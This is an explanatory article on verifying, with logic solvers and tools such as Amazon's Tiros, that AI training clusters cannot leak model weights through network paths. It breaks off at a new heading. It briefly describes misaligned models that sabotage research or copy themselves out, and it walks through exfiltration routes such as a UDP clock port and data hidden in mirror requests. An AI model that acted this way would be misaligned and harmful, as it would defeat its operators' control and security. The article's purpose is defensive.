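# Network reachability verification for isolating AI training clusters

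## What isolating an AI training cluster means

Network reachability verification uses a computer network's settings to work out where data could travel in it. A program turns the settings into logic and answers reachability queries about whether any packet of a given kind can get from a particular source to a particular destination. This requires no test traffic. Amazon and Microsoft have used such tools on their production networks for years.

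An AI cluster is a large set of machines with AI chips (accelerators), connected by networks fast enough that the whole set can act as one computer. Some clusters train models, while others run finished models to answer requests (inference). Operators want to keep a cluster's contents from leaking out, and an outside auditor may want proof that they do. Whether a reachability tool can provide it depends on what "isolated" means, and operators use the word for several quite different arrangements.

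### Inside an AI data centre

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, divides an AI data centre into four zones by function. The computing zone contains the accelerators on which models train and run. The data storage zone holds datasets, saved models and the checkpoints saved during training so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. The access zone connects the data centre to the outside. People log in there, an AI gateway routes model requests to the right servers, and data transfer nodes move bulk data in and out. Administrators work through the management zone, which also contains the job scheduler, logs and monitoring.

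Guo and Tomlinson don't require everything leaving the cluster to pass through the access zone. They allow an AI gateway inside the computing zone when AI agents need one there, and they discuss companies that train one model across several data centres over long-distance fibre. They leave the building, its power and cooling controls and its staff to a companion effort. The zones divide the cluster by function and don't show where the cables run.

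A manufacturer's plans are a better guide to the cables. NVIDIA (2025) names five networks in its reference design for a cluster that can grow past 9,000 accelerators.

| Network | What it joins | Link to the outside in the design |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | The 72 accelerators within one rack | None |
| Compute fabric | Accelerators in different racks | None |
| Storage network | Servers and high-speed storage | None of its own |
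| In-band management network (the ordinary network) | Servers, cluster services and users | Uplink to software registries, code repositories and data sources |
| Out-of-band management network | The management ports of every device | Routes to the owner's wider network |

NVLink carries the heavy traffic within a rack, and the compute fabric carries it between racks. On current Vera Rubin hardware, each accelerator gets 3.6 terabytes a second within its rack and 0.2 terabytes (1.6 terabits) a second between racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The in-band network is the obvious route out of the cluster, since software and data have to come from outside. The out-of-band network is easier to overlook. It connects to the management controllers, small processors that can restart a server or replace its firmware, and ordinary users should not have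 access to it.

In NVIDIA's design, storage, in-band and out-of-band traffic cross some of the same switches. NVIDIA separates them with VXLAN, which runs several virtual networks over one physical network. This matters for verification because the separation depends on configuration, and a wrong setting can connect networks that the diagram shows as separate. The 2025 design deliberately connects two of them at one point, where it passes both out-of-band and in-band routes to the owner's network.

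### How a packet finds its way out

Networks carry data in small blocks called packets. Each packet has a header containing the sender's address, the receiver's address, a protocol and, usually, two port numbers. A port number identifies a program on a machine. Encrypted web servers, for instance, normally listen on port 443.

An IPv4 address is 32 bits long and is written as four numbers between 0 and 255. The notation 10.20.0.0/16 describes a range of addresses. The "/16" means that all addresses in the range share the first 16 bits, here 10.20. The other 16 bits can take any value, so the range contains 65,536 addresses, from 10.20.0.0 to 10.20.255.255.

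Say a cluster uses that range, and a program on the machine 10.20.3.7 tries to send a file to a web server outside, at 203.0.113.9. The packets travel one device at a time. Each device looks up the destination in its forwarding table, a list of address ranges with the next hop for each. One line of the table is a route. Two lines are enough here:

| Destination range | Next hop |
|---|---|
| 10.20.0.0/16 | The cluster's own switches |
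| 0.0.0.0/0 | The gateway |

The web server's address is outside 10.20.0.0/16 but inside 0.0.0.0/0, which fixes no bits and so covers every address. Engineers call that line the default route, and it applies to packets that no more specific line matches. It sends them to the gateway, the device that connects the cluster's network to another network.

Packets may be checked against an access control list (ACL), an ordered list of rules that permit or deny packets by address, port and protocol. Typically, the first rule that matches a packet determines whether it gets through. Suppose rule 1 permits traffic to 203.0.113.9 on port 443 and rule 2 denies everything. A file sent to that address and port gets through, but the same file sent to 203.0.113.10 does not. If the two rules are swapped, nothing gets through. A firewall is a device or service that applies such rules and often inspects some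 content as well.

The gateway usually also translates addresses. Addresses that begin with 10 are for private use, and the public internet does not carry traffic to them, so a reply to 10.20.3.7 would never arrive. The gateway replaces the private source address with a public one on the way out and reverses the change for the reply. Machines that have only private addresses are not necessarily isolated, because address translation exists to let them reach the outside.

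In a public cloud such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, customers build all of this in software. A virtual private cloud (VPC) is an isolated virtual network whose address ranges, routes, ACLs and gateways the customer sets through the provider's controls. Anyone with the right password can add a gateway in seconds without connecting a cable.

A network's control plane works out where traffic should go, and its data plane moves the packets. A person can type in the routes on a small network, but on a large one the devices exchange the address ranges they can reach, through protocols such as BGP, and compute their forwarding tables from that information. In *Network Fabrics*, the networking chapter of NVIDIA's newer reference design for its Rubin systems (NVIDIA, 2026), the main uplink carries the default route out of the cluster, which the cluster can learn by BGP from the owner's network. An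 auditor who read only the cluster's own settings could miss this route, the most important line in the table, because a neighbouring device supplies it.

### Whom the isolation has to stop

A model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, are the thing most worth stealing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that the weights embody the computing, data and engineering that went into a model, and that a thief who has them needs only the model's architecture and modest computing power to run it without restrictions.

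The IAPS think tank report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that the size of model weights helps defenders, because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers and moving them unnoticed is harder than moving an idea. Size helps less when the network connection is fast. In its 2025 design, NVIDIA recommends at least two 100-gigabit links to the owner's network, and two such links at full speed would carry a terabyte in 40 seconds.

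Guo and Tomlinson spend as much effort on people and products that the operator has let in as on the more familiar threat of a foreign intelligence service breaking in. Employees, contractors and administrators can abuse their access. Suppliers can ship hardware or software with a backdoor. In December 2022, attackers inserted a malicious package called torchtriton among the components that PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, depends on. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, because agents act autonomously.

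In one version of the last of these, the model itself works against its operators. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat misaligned or compromised models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, and their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

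These cases look much alike from the network's side. In each, code on a machine inside the boundary tries to send data out, and a missing route stops the spy's code and the model's code equally well. Isolation is appealing in large part because it works without anyone having to guess who the culprit will be.

How strong the isolation must be depends on the adversary, and RAND's five security levels have become the common scale. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to thwart, and has a benchmark listing the measures that experts considered the minimum.

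| Level | Attackers the system should thwart | Some of what the benchmark asks of storage and network |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Commercial network security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, and never over unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central weight storage behind narrow software interfaces |
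| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated weight storage, with special hardware at every external interface |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND believed that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined state.

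The SL5 standard is an attempt to specify that top level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from the leading AI companies, released version 0.1 as a preliminary draft in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues describe the adversary as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the job with a budget of up to $1 billion. A correct firewall is a small part of the defence against such an adversary. RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, including bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Reachability verification applies most directly to one of them, which RAND calls "incorrect configuration or security policy implementation".

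Guo and Tomlinson note that established standards specifically for AI data centre security are lacking, so auditors don't yet have one to apply. Standards are being developed, though, and NIST (2026) put both the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3 on the programme of a workshop in July.

### Three grades of isolation

An operator can stop the file from the machine at 10.20.3.7 in three ways, and people have called the result "isolated" in each case.

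The weakest form of isolation is a private network with an allowlist. The default route stays in the routing table, outsiders cannot open connections inward, and a firewall permits outbound traffic only to named destinations. Microsoft's cloud offers this for clusters that run under Kubernetes, a system for deploying software across many machines. *AI Inferencing in Air-Gapped Environments*, by the Microsoft engineer damocelj (2026), calls the arrangement fail-open because it protects only as well as the firewall's rules do. If an administrator means to permit the single address 203.0.113.9 but types 203.0.113.0/24, the firewall permits 256 addresses. Every legitimate job still runs, so nothing draws attention to the mistake.

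Alternatively, the operator can remove the route. With no default route and no gateway, the packet for 203.0.113.9 matches no line in the routing table, and the device drops it. Outbound traffic has no firewall to reach, so an overly permissive firewall rule can't let it out. Microsoft also sells this design, as a network-isolated cluster, and damocelj describes how to set one up to run a language model. The cluster still needs software, so a registry inside the customer's network fetches it from public sources and keeps copies. The cluster also needs the model's weights. In one of damocelj's two solutions, a separate machine called a "jump box" downloads them from the internet and puts them in a folder that the cluster can read.

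damocelj calls the result air-gapped, which stretches the term. Users still reach the model through a VPN, an encrypted connection into the private network. The shared folder is more troubling. If the cluster can write to it as well as read from it, a program inside could leave a file there and the jump box could send it on to the internet. The jump box would then be a relay: a machine that ends one connection and opens another, so that data passes through although no single packet makes the whole trip. A query about packets from the cluster to the internet would find nothing wrong.

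A physical air gap is the strictest arrangement. No cable or radio link joins the cluster to any outside network, and data enters or leaves only when somebody carries it. Thiergart and colleagues require this for what they call the SL5 Network, prohibiting external connections and banning wireless devices from the rooms. The network can span several sites, joined by encrypted links that pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, smaller networks for the machines that handle the weights directly. Their draft also describes these enclaves as "air-gapped", although code goes in and requests to the model cross the boundary, under a hard cap on outbound bandwidth.

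An air-gapped cluster can still be attacked. RAND's list of 38 attack vectors includes digital access to air-gapped networks.

A reachability tool has a different task at each grade of isolation. With an allowlist, isolation depends on a set of rules that may run to thousands of lines, and these tools are best at checking such rules exhaustively. With no route out, the tool has to confirm that no route exists through any device or any gateway that someone could have attached. It can contribute much less to verifying an air gap, because the claim concerns cables, and an analysis of the records will miss any cable that nobody recorded. Traffic crosses the boundary of a Weight Enclave by design, so the tool again has to check rules, one layer further in.

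### The property to prove

Informally, an operator wants to show that *no data leaves the cluster except by the listed exits*. An egress path is any route by which data can leave the cluster for an outside network. The property holds when every egress path is on the list.

Checking whether a training cluster is isolated requires a defined boundary and a specific list of permitted connections. In NVIDIA's 2025 design, the owner is expected to connect the cluster to the building management system, which runs the cooling and power. If the operator draws the boundary around the accelerators alone, the check will miss that link. Each entry on the list must specify a destination, port and protocol, because a router can't match a packet against a purpose such as "software updates".

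The list also has to include replies, because a machine inside sends data out when it replies to a connection opened from outside. A policy that blocks outbound connections but accepts inbound ones is therefore much weaker than it sounds.

A training cluster can aim for an almost empty list of permitted outside connections. Datasets, code and software go in, and mostly just the finished model and some records of the run have to come out. A single transfer node, or a courier with an encrypted drive, could handle this without a permanent internet link. The main exception is training spread over several sites, which needs fast links between them throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues confine each Weight Enclave to one facility and forbid direct network links between enclaves, and they concede that this may make geographically distributed training infeasible.

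An inference cluster doesn't have this option, because it exists to answer people outside, and every answer is data leaving. RAND's working assumption was that commercial models need to be available online. The AI gateway therefore goes on the list, and the proof can establish only that traffic leaves through the gateway and nowhere else. It doesn't cover what passes through the gateway. In a distillation attack, for example, someone sends a model many ordinary queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers, and every packet takes a permitted path.

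It is still unclear how far an inference site could go towards the stricter grades. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. RAND is more optimistic in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which proposes sites that operators could build now with proven technology. These sites would rely on strict partitions and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

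## How a network becomes a formula that can be checked

Whether a cluster has an egress path depends on how its routes, ACLs and gateways work together, and an engineer who reads them one by one can miss a combination that lets traffic out. *On Static Reachability Analysis of IP Networks* (Xie, Greenberg and colleagues, 2005) showed how to use a snapshot of every router's settings to compute which packets a network can deliver. The method was only a proposal, and working tools came later.

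Amazon's tool for its own cloud, Tiros, is typical. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes how Tiros combines a specification, a configuration snapshot and a reachability query into a logical formula. The specification sets out how each type of component behaves, such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules. The snapshot records one network's settings and layout at one moment. A general-purpose program, called a solver, then decides whether anything can make the formula true.

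### A packet with every field blank

The formula describes a packet header whose contents are still unknown. Mai, Khurshid and colleagues (2011), in *Debugging the Data Plane with Anteater*, call this a symbolic packet. A simple version has five fields:

| Field | Bits |
|---|---|
| Protocol (6 for TCP, 17 for UDP) | 8 |
| Source address | 32 |
| Destination address | 32 |
| Source port | 16 |
| Destination port | 16 |

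That makes 104 unknown bits. TCP, which carries most web and file traffic, sets up a connection before sending data, while UDP sends packets without one.

Each device becomes a condition on the bits of the packet header. For instance, a link from a router to a storage server is open only to headers whose destination is in the server's range. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* (Bayless, Backes and colleagues) defines a feasible path as one on which every component accepts the header both as it arrives and as it leaves. The solver looks for a header and a path that together meet all the conditions.

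If there are values that make the formula true, the formula is satisfiable and the model contains a leak. The solver returns those values, which give the operator a concrete packet and the path it would take as a counterexample. If no such values exist, the formula is unsatisfiable and the model contains no leak. The query has to exclude the exits on the permitted list, or the first counterexample may be legitimate traffic.

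An analysis is exhaustive if it finds a path whenever its model contains one. Bayless and colleagues say Tiros is exhaustive, but only for the subset of Amazon's network features it supports.

Sending test packets can't give the same assurance, because there are too many possible packets to try. In *Checking Firewall Equivalence with Z3*, an engineer at Azure, Microsoft's cloud, describes replacing the rules that protect its machines and needing to know that the new firewalls would treat every packet as the old ones had. The article puts the number of possible packets at 2⁸⁰, which would take 38 million years to try at a billion a second. The solver Z3 took a fraction of a second to determine whether the old and new firewalls were equivalent. A 104-bit header has about 2 × 10³¹ possible values, which would take some 6 × 10¹⁴ years to try at the same speed.

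### A small cluster with a leak

Suppose a training cluster has three subnets. The machines with GPUs (the usual kind of accelerator) are in 10.20.0.0/16 and the storage servers in 10.30.0.0/24. A package mirror in 10.40.0.0/24 keeps copies of public software, and it may fetch from the internet. The GPU subnet has this ACL for outbound traffic, in which the first matching rule wins:

| Rule | Action | Protocol | Destination | Port | Purpose |
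|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permit | TCP | 10.30.0.0/24 | 2049 | Reading and writing files |
| 2 | Permit | TCP | 10.40.0.0/24 | 443 | Installing software |
| 3 | Permit | UDP | Anywhere | 123 | Setting the clock |
| 4 | Deny | Any | Anywhere | Any | |

The subnet's routing table has a line for each of the three ranges. It also has a default route to a NAT gateway, which translates addresses. Somebody added that route so the machines could download drivers during installation, and nobody removed it. The operator believes that the GPU machines can't reach the internet, and wants to know whether any packet from them can get through the gateway.

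To turn a first-match ACL into logic, a tool has to add to each rule the condition that no earlier rule matched. If m₁ means "the packet matches rule 1", and so on, a packet gets through when this is true:

```
m₁  OR  (NOT m₁ AND m₂)  OR  (NOT m₁ AND NOT m₂ AND m₃)
```

Rule 4 denies packets, so it adds no term to the expression. The first three rules all permit, so their order doesn't matter and the expression simplifies to "m₁ OR m₂ OR m₃". But if rule 4 came first, it would add "NOT m₄" to every term. Every packet matches rule 4, so every term would be false and no packet would get out.

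Routing tables work differently, because the most specific matching line wins wherever it stands. The default route therefore applies only to destinations outside the three listed ranges. The whole formula for a leak is:

```
source in 10.20.0.0/16
AND (  (protocol = TCP AND destination in 10.30.0.0/24 AND destination port = 2049)
    OR (protocol = TCP AND destination in 10.40.0.0/24 AND destination port = 443)
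    OR (protocol = UDP AND destination port = 123)  )
AND destination not in 10.20.0.0/16
AND destination not in 10.30.0.0/24
AND destination not in 10.40.0.0/24
```

The first line comes from the query, the bracket from the ACL and the last three lines from the default route. For simplicity, the gateway accepts every packet it receives. "Destination in 10.30.0.0/24" is shorthand for saying that the first 24 bits of the destination address are those of 10.30.0.

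This one is small enough to solve by hand. The storage rule needs a destination in 10.30.0.0/24, which the default route excludes, so no packet can use both. The mirror rule fails in the same way. The clock rule puts no condition on the destination at all, so any outside address will do. A solver might return this counterexample:

| Protocol | Source | Source port | Destination | Destination port |
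|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (UDP) | 10.20.3.7 | 40000 | 203.0.113.9 | 123 |

The leak requires both the clock rule and the forgotten route, each of which looks harmless in its own file. The ACL checks only the port number, so a program on a GPU machine can split a file into UDP packets and send them to port 123 on an outside server set up to receive them.

Random testing might well have caught this leak. About 2⁶⁴ headers satisfy the formula, or one in every trillion possible headers, so a tester sending a billion random headers a second would hit one in about 18 minutes on average. If the mistake had instead been a rule that let one machine reach one outside address on one port, only the source port would be free to vary, and the same search would take about 10 billion years. An operator whose test finds nothing therefore still can't tell whether the network is closed or has a narrow leak.

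To fix the clock rule, the operator sets up a clock server inside the storage subnet, at 10.30.0.5, and permits UDP on port 123 to that address only. The third line of the bracket becomes:

```
(protocol = UDP AND destination = 10.30.0.5 AND destination port = 123)
```

Now each permit rule requires a destination in a range that the default route excludes. No header can satisfy both, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Three comparisons cover all 2¹⁰⁴ headers because each one rules out a very large group at once.

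The clock server's address affects the result. If the operator had put the server at 10.50.0.5 and forgotten to add a route for it, its packets would have matched the default route and gone to the gateway, and the solver would have returned another counterexample.

The default route is still in the table, so only the ACL now isolates the cluster. The result is "unsatisfiable" whether one barrier blocks the traffic or several. An operator can check for a second barrier by deleting the ACL from the model and running the query again. In this cluster the formula becomes satisfiable, which means one careless edit to the ACL could reopen the leak. If the operator also removes the default route from the GPU subnet's table, the formula is unsatisfiable even without the ACL.

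### Devices that rewrite the packet

The gateway in this example changes the leaking packet's source address from 10.20.3.7 to a public one, say 198.51.100.4. A formula with only one header can't describe this, because its source field can't hold both addresses. Suppose an engineer adds the correct condition that packets on the internet have public source addresses. No single header can meet that condition and also have a source address in the GPU subnet, so the formula becomes unsatisfiable, and the tool reports that the network is isolated even though it leaks.

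Mai and colleagues solved this by giving the packet a separate header for each hop. A device that changes nothing adds the condition that the header after it equals the header before it. For the gateway, the conditions are roughly these:

```
after.source           = 198.51.100.4
after.destination      = before.destination
after.destination port = before.destination port
after.protocol         = before.protocol
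```

The list omits the source port because NAT gateways on Amazon's cloud change it too, according to AWS's *Reachability Analyzer explanation codes*. The formula doesn't constrain it. The two headers together have 208 bits. If the snapshot doesn't record which public address the gateway will use, the first condition can allow any address in the gateway's pool. This looser condition may cause a false alarm, but it won't make the check miss a leak.

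Tiros needs fewer headers because it adds one only where a device rewrites the packet. It makes several copies of the network map, each with its own header, and connects the exit of each device that rewrites packets to the next copy (Bayless et al.).

Packet rewriting makes it hard to determine how many copies are enough. Without rewriting, a packet that returns to a device it has already visited will loop forever, so a tool can ignore any path with more hops than the network has devices. A rewritten packet can return with a different header and take a different route, so this limit could exclude real paths. Mai and colleagues expect the limit to be enough in practice but concede that it guarantees nothing in theory. An auditor who relies on a tool's claim to be exhaustive should therefore ask how many rewrites it allowed for.

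### Chains of connections

Even with the clock rule fixed and the default route gone, the example cluster still has an indirect path to the internet, because the GPU machines are allowed to connect to the mirror, which is allowed to connect to the internet.

Suppose the mirror will fetch a file from any web address that a machine requests. A program on a GPU machine can then request a file from a thief's server and include a piece of stolen data in the web address. The mirror passes the request on, and the thief reads the data from the server's log. At 100 bytes a request and 1,000 requests a second, sending a terabyte of model weights would take almost four months, but a password would fit in one request.

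The query about the GPU subnet and the internet misses traffic relayed by the mirror. The mirror's software creates a new packet with a source address in 10.40.0.0/24, but the formula covers only packets from 10.20.0.0/16. Adding the conditions for a NAT gateway wouldn't fix this, because they keep the packet's original destination, which the mirror's software replaces.

A tool can look for relays by asking about connections instead of packets. Backes and colleagues publish a rule of this kind for SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to another machine:

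```
canSshTunnel(A, B) ← canSsh(A, B)
canSshTunnel(A, B) ← canSshTunnel(A, C) AND canSshTunnel(C, B)
```

The arrow means "if". Machine A can tunnel to machine B if it can connect to B directly, or if it can tunnel to some machine C that can tunnel to B. The second line is recursive: it uses canSshTunnel to define canSshTunnel, so it covers chains of any length. The same pattern works for any kind of connection:

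```
canPass(A, B) ← canConnect(A, B)
canPass(A, B) ← canPass(A, C) AND canPass(C, B)
```

The tool gets each canConnect fact from an ordinary reachability query. Here it finds canConnect(GPU machine, mirror) and canConnect(mirror, internet), so the second line gives canPass(GPU machine, internet).

These two lines still miss some relays, because they follow connections only in the direction in which somebody opens them. Data can flow both ways once a connection is open. In damocelj's design, the cluster and the jump box that fetches its model weights both connect to the server that holds their shared folder. The server connects to neither, so a search that starts from the cluster stops at the folder. One more line fixes this:

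```
canPass(A, B) ← canConnect(B, A)
```

With that line, the rule reports far too many paths, because it assumes every machine will relay data even though the model has no information about what software a machine runs or who has its passwords. The SSH rule has a milder form of the same problem, since being able to reach a machine's SSH port doesn't mean being able to log in. If an employee's laptop can read results from the storage servers and also browse the web, the rule reports a path from the GPU machines through storage and the laptop to the internet. Almost any cluster without a physical air gap will fail this check.

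The obvious remedy is a list of the machines that can really pass data on:

```
canPass(A, B) ← canPass(A, C) AND mayRelay(C) AND canPass(C, B)
```

If the list contains only the mirror, the path through storage and the laptop disappears and the path through the mirror remains. But a person has to write the list, and the solver can't check that person's judgement about the software. The list is also wrong if an attacker takes over a storage server, because the attacker can make it relay anything. Against the most capable attackers, the longer report may be more accurate. It makes sense to run both versions, and to treat the short report as valid only while the machines left off the list behave as intended.

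### Engines for solving the formula

Writing the formula is quick, but deciding whether it has a solution can be hard. Mai and colleagues showed that the problem is easy if devices use only the destination address, and NP-complete once they also filter packets. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three ways to satisfy it, such as "bit 5 is 1". Each clause becomes a pair of neighbouring routers joined by three parallel links, one for each option, and each link admits only packets with the required value in one bit. A packet can cross the whole chain of routers only if its bits solve the puzzle. Real networks are rarely this hard to check, and engines that would be too slow in the worst case work well on them.

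Mai and colleagues' tool, Anteater, uses a SAT solver, which decides whether a formula made of true-or-false variables can be true. (An SMT solver, such as Z3, also handles numbers, strings of bits or graphs.) Anteater builds its formula backwards from the destination. A device can reach the destination in one hop if it has an open link to the destination, in two hops if it has an open link to a device that can reach the destination in one, and so on.

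The team tried Anteater on their university's network, with 178 routers and more than 70,000 computers. Anteater found 23 real faults and raised five false alarms. Most of the faults were routing loops and outdated rules, but one router had exposed its web management page. Anteater read the forwarding tables the routers were actually using, so it could also catch errors made by the routers' software. Its main inconvenience was that each run produced only one counterexample, which the team had to exclude before rerunning the tool to find the next.

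*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) avoids this by working with whole sets of headers. It represents a set as a string in which each position is 0, 1 or x, where x means "either". The original clock rule, for example, has 00010001 in the protocol field, 0000000001111011 in the destination port and x everywhere else. To find the headers that match two strings, a program compares them position by position. Where one string has an x, the result takes the other string's value. If one string has a 0 where the other has a 1, no header matches both.

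The program starts with every header the source could send and pushes that set through the network. A firewall removes part of the set, and a NAT gateway overwrites the source address bits. The result is the complete set of headers that can reach the destination. This is more useful to an auditor than a single counterexample, because the auditor can compare the whole set with the list of permitted exits.

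Sets like these tend to break into fragments. Subtracting 10.20.0.0/16 from the set of all addresses leaves a set that takes 16 strings to describe, one for each fixed bit, and the fragments multiply as more rules apply. Kazemian and colleagues' program puts off such subtractions for as long as possible, and their tests took more than 400 times as long without this delay. With all their optimisations, a laptop took 151 seconds to build a model of Stanford University's backbone network, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 ACL rules. A reachability test then took 13 seconds on average.

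They also acknowledge that checking snapshots misses any problem that appears and disappears between two of them. For example, somebody could add a gateway, send a file through it and delete it before the next snapshot. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) addresses this for networks in which a central controller installs every forwarding rule. The tool sits between the controller and the devices and checks each new rule before it takes effect, usually within hundreds of microseconds.

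It is fast because it groups packets that every device treats the same way and rechecks only the groups that a new rule affects. In the example cluster, the roughly four billion addresses outside the three subnets need only one check for each of four ranges: one below 10.20.0.0/16, one above 10.40.0.0/24 and two in the gaps between the subnets. But the prototype couldn't handle devices that rewrite headers, so it couldn't have followed the leaking packet through the NAT gateway.

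Rewriting also makes it hard to divide a large model among several computers, because changing a packet's header may move the packet from one computer's share to another's. Chou, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Distributed Data Plane Verification with Intent-based Slicing*, note that a model of an entire network can need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Their tool, Scylla, builds only the part needed for a given query. In small-scale tests of one query at a time, it was 149 to 1,362 times as fast as tools that build the whole model. It stores sets of packets as binary decision diagrams, a compact way of writing a long series of yes-or-no tests.

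Datalog is a language of facts and rules. A Datalog engine applies the rules to the facts repeatedly until it derives no new facts. This suits recursive rules, and Backes and colleagues wrote their SSH rule in Datalog. For plain reachability queries, Tiros can use either a Datalog engine or an SMT solver, and neither was faster on every network they tried.

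## Tiros and AWS's reachability tools

Amazon demonstrated Tiros in 2016, according to Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, and customers of its cloud, AWS, now use it through three products. Amazon Inspector has used Tiros since 2018 to list the virtual machine ports that outsiders can reach. VPC Reachability Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2020, checks whether one source can reach one destination. Network Access Analyzer searches a customer's network for paths that match a description. Inspector checks inbound traffic, so an operator looking for egress paths needs the two analyzers.

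Amazon promotes this kind of analysis as a way to reduce the risk that sensitive data leaks from one partition of a network to another (DaCosta 2026, *Using mathematics to validate network configurations*). Backes and colleagues report that the hedge fund Bridgewater has used Tiros to look for routes by which data could leave its network. But Tiros's results depend on how fully it describes AWS networking, and AWS's documentation lists several kinds of path out of a network that its reachability tools don't analyse.

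### A specification of Amazon's network

In 2019, AWS offered more than 30 virtual networking features, from subnets to load balancers. The Datalog version of the Tiros specification for these features has about 50 types, 200 predicates and more than 240 rules. A type is a kind of object, such as a subnet or an instance (AWS's word for a virtual machine). A predicate is a statement about objects that can be true or false, such as "this instance is in that subnet".

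If instance 1234 is in a subnet called "web", the snapshot contains this line:

```
hasSubnet(instance1234, subnetweb)
```

A mistake in the specification can give the same wrong answer to every customer who uses the affected feature, while a fact missing from a customer's snapshot affects only that customer. An outside auditor has to test Tiros through the customer products, because only other AWS services can use it directly, according to AWS's *Required API permissions for Network Access Analyzer*.

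Tiros can answer questions about settings as well as packets. Backes and colleagues give the example of asking which instances in the web subnet have the tag "Bastion". The claim that a VPC has no gateway attached is also about settings, and checking it requires no reasoning about packets.

Backes and colleagues call their work the first complete formalisation of AWS networking and say it covers the entire network service stack. Bayless and colleagues later limited their claim to the supported features, which fits the current documentation better. Amazon keeps adding features, and Tiros can't find a path through a new one until someone writes it into the specification.

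### Three encodings

In 2019, Tiros could use any of three engines. Each works with a different kind of logic, so the team maintained three encodings of the network's behaviour.

Soufflé is a Datalog engine that in one run can return every instance the internet can reach. A query for these instances can be narrower than it looks. The SSH query that Backes and colleagues print, for example, fixes the outside machine's port at 40000, so as written it would miss a firewall rule that admits SSH traffic only from port 50000.

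MonoSAT is an SMT solver that can reason about graphs. Each node in the graph is a component, such as an instance, a network interface, a subnet, a routing table or a gateway. Each edge is a step that a packet might take between two components, and the packet's header determines whether the edge can be on. For the GPU machine at 10.20.3.7 in the example cluster, two of the conditions would be:

```
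source ≠ 10.20.3.7       IMPLIES  edge(interface, GPU subnet) is off
destination ≠ 10.20.3.7  IMPLIES  edge(GPU subnet, interface) is off
```

The first condition stops the machine from sending packets under another machine's address, and the second stops it from receiving packets meant for another machine. The default route would need conditions like this one:

```
destination in 10.30.0.0/24  IMPLIES  edge(GPU routing table, NAT gateway) is off
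```

To pose a query, Tiros adds a start node and an end node. It draws edges from the start node to each source and from each destination to the end node, then requires a path from start to end. To find which instances the internet can reach over SSH, it connects the start node to the internet and every instance to the end node, and fixes the protocol at TCP and the destination port at 22. An isolation query would instead connect the start node to every GPU machine and every gateway to the end node. The solver then looks for a packet header that keeps every edge enabled along some path from start to end.

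MonoSAT works on the graph directly, whereas Anteater had to encode paths hop by hop. Adding an edge never breaks a path, so partway through its search MonoSAT can treat every undecided edge as present. If the start still can't reach the end, no choice of the remaining header bits will create a path, and the solver can discard all those headers together.

Vampire proves theorems in first-order logic, a general language for statements about "every" object or "some" object. Tiros ran it in two modes at once, one searching for a contradiction and the other for an example that satisfied the formula, and used whichever result came first. Vampire scaled badly. In first-order logic, objects outside the snapshot could exist unless the formula rules them out, so the formula must state that every instance is instance 1, or instance 2, and so on. A network with 10,000 instances needs a statement with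 10,000 alternatives. Vampire combines statements to derive new ones, and Backes and colleagues, who left it out of their measurements, explain that provers of this type handle very long statements poorly.

Separate encodings can help catch errors. If Soufflé and MonoSAT give different answers about the same network, at least one encoding is wrong. But comparing the answers won't reveal a feature that the engineers misunderstood or omitted in both encodings.

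### Speed in 2019

Backes and colleagues ran the other two engines on 10,000 network snapshots, chosen at random from those that Inspector evaluated in December 2018.

| Seconds per snapshot | Soufflé | MonoSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Median | 5.1 | 1.39 |
| 90th percentile | 5.5 | 1.79 |
| Slowest | 45.1 | 2.6 |

These networks were fairly small, and the largest produced 7,517 facts for Soufflé. To find the engines' limits, the team generated five series of artificial networks with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 instances, and queried each network for all open paths from the internet to any instance. Soufflé handled 10,000 instances in most series but never 100,000. MonoSAT handled 100,000 in most series.

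In one series, though, Soufflé was faster than MonoSAT, taking 81 seconds on a network of 10,000 instances where MonoSAT took almost an hour. MonoSAT needed a separate call for each of the network's vast number of distinct paths, while Soufflé derives the answers together. Soufflé spent about 45 seconds of each run compiling the query, which Amazon could avoid by storing compiled queries.

This weakness matters less for an isolated cluster, which should have no unintended paths to list. If one call finds the formula unsatisfiable, no path exists and the query is answered. Bayless and colleagues later timed 1,000 queries from Reachability Analyzer for which no path existed. MonoSAT took 2.1 seconds on average to establish this, and 7.4 seconds or less for 99 per cent of the queries.

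These measurements are several years old, but they suggest that a cluster's size alone won't prevent a reachability check. A cluster with 9,000 accelerators has several in each machine, so it has far fewer machines than the largest networks in the 2019 tests.

### How many settings block the way

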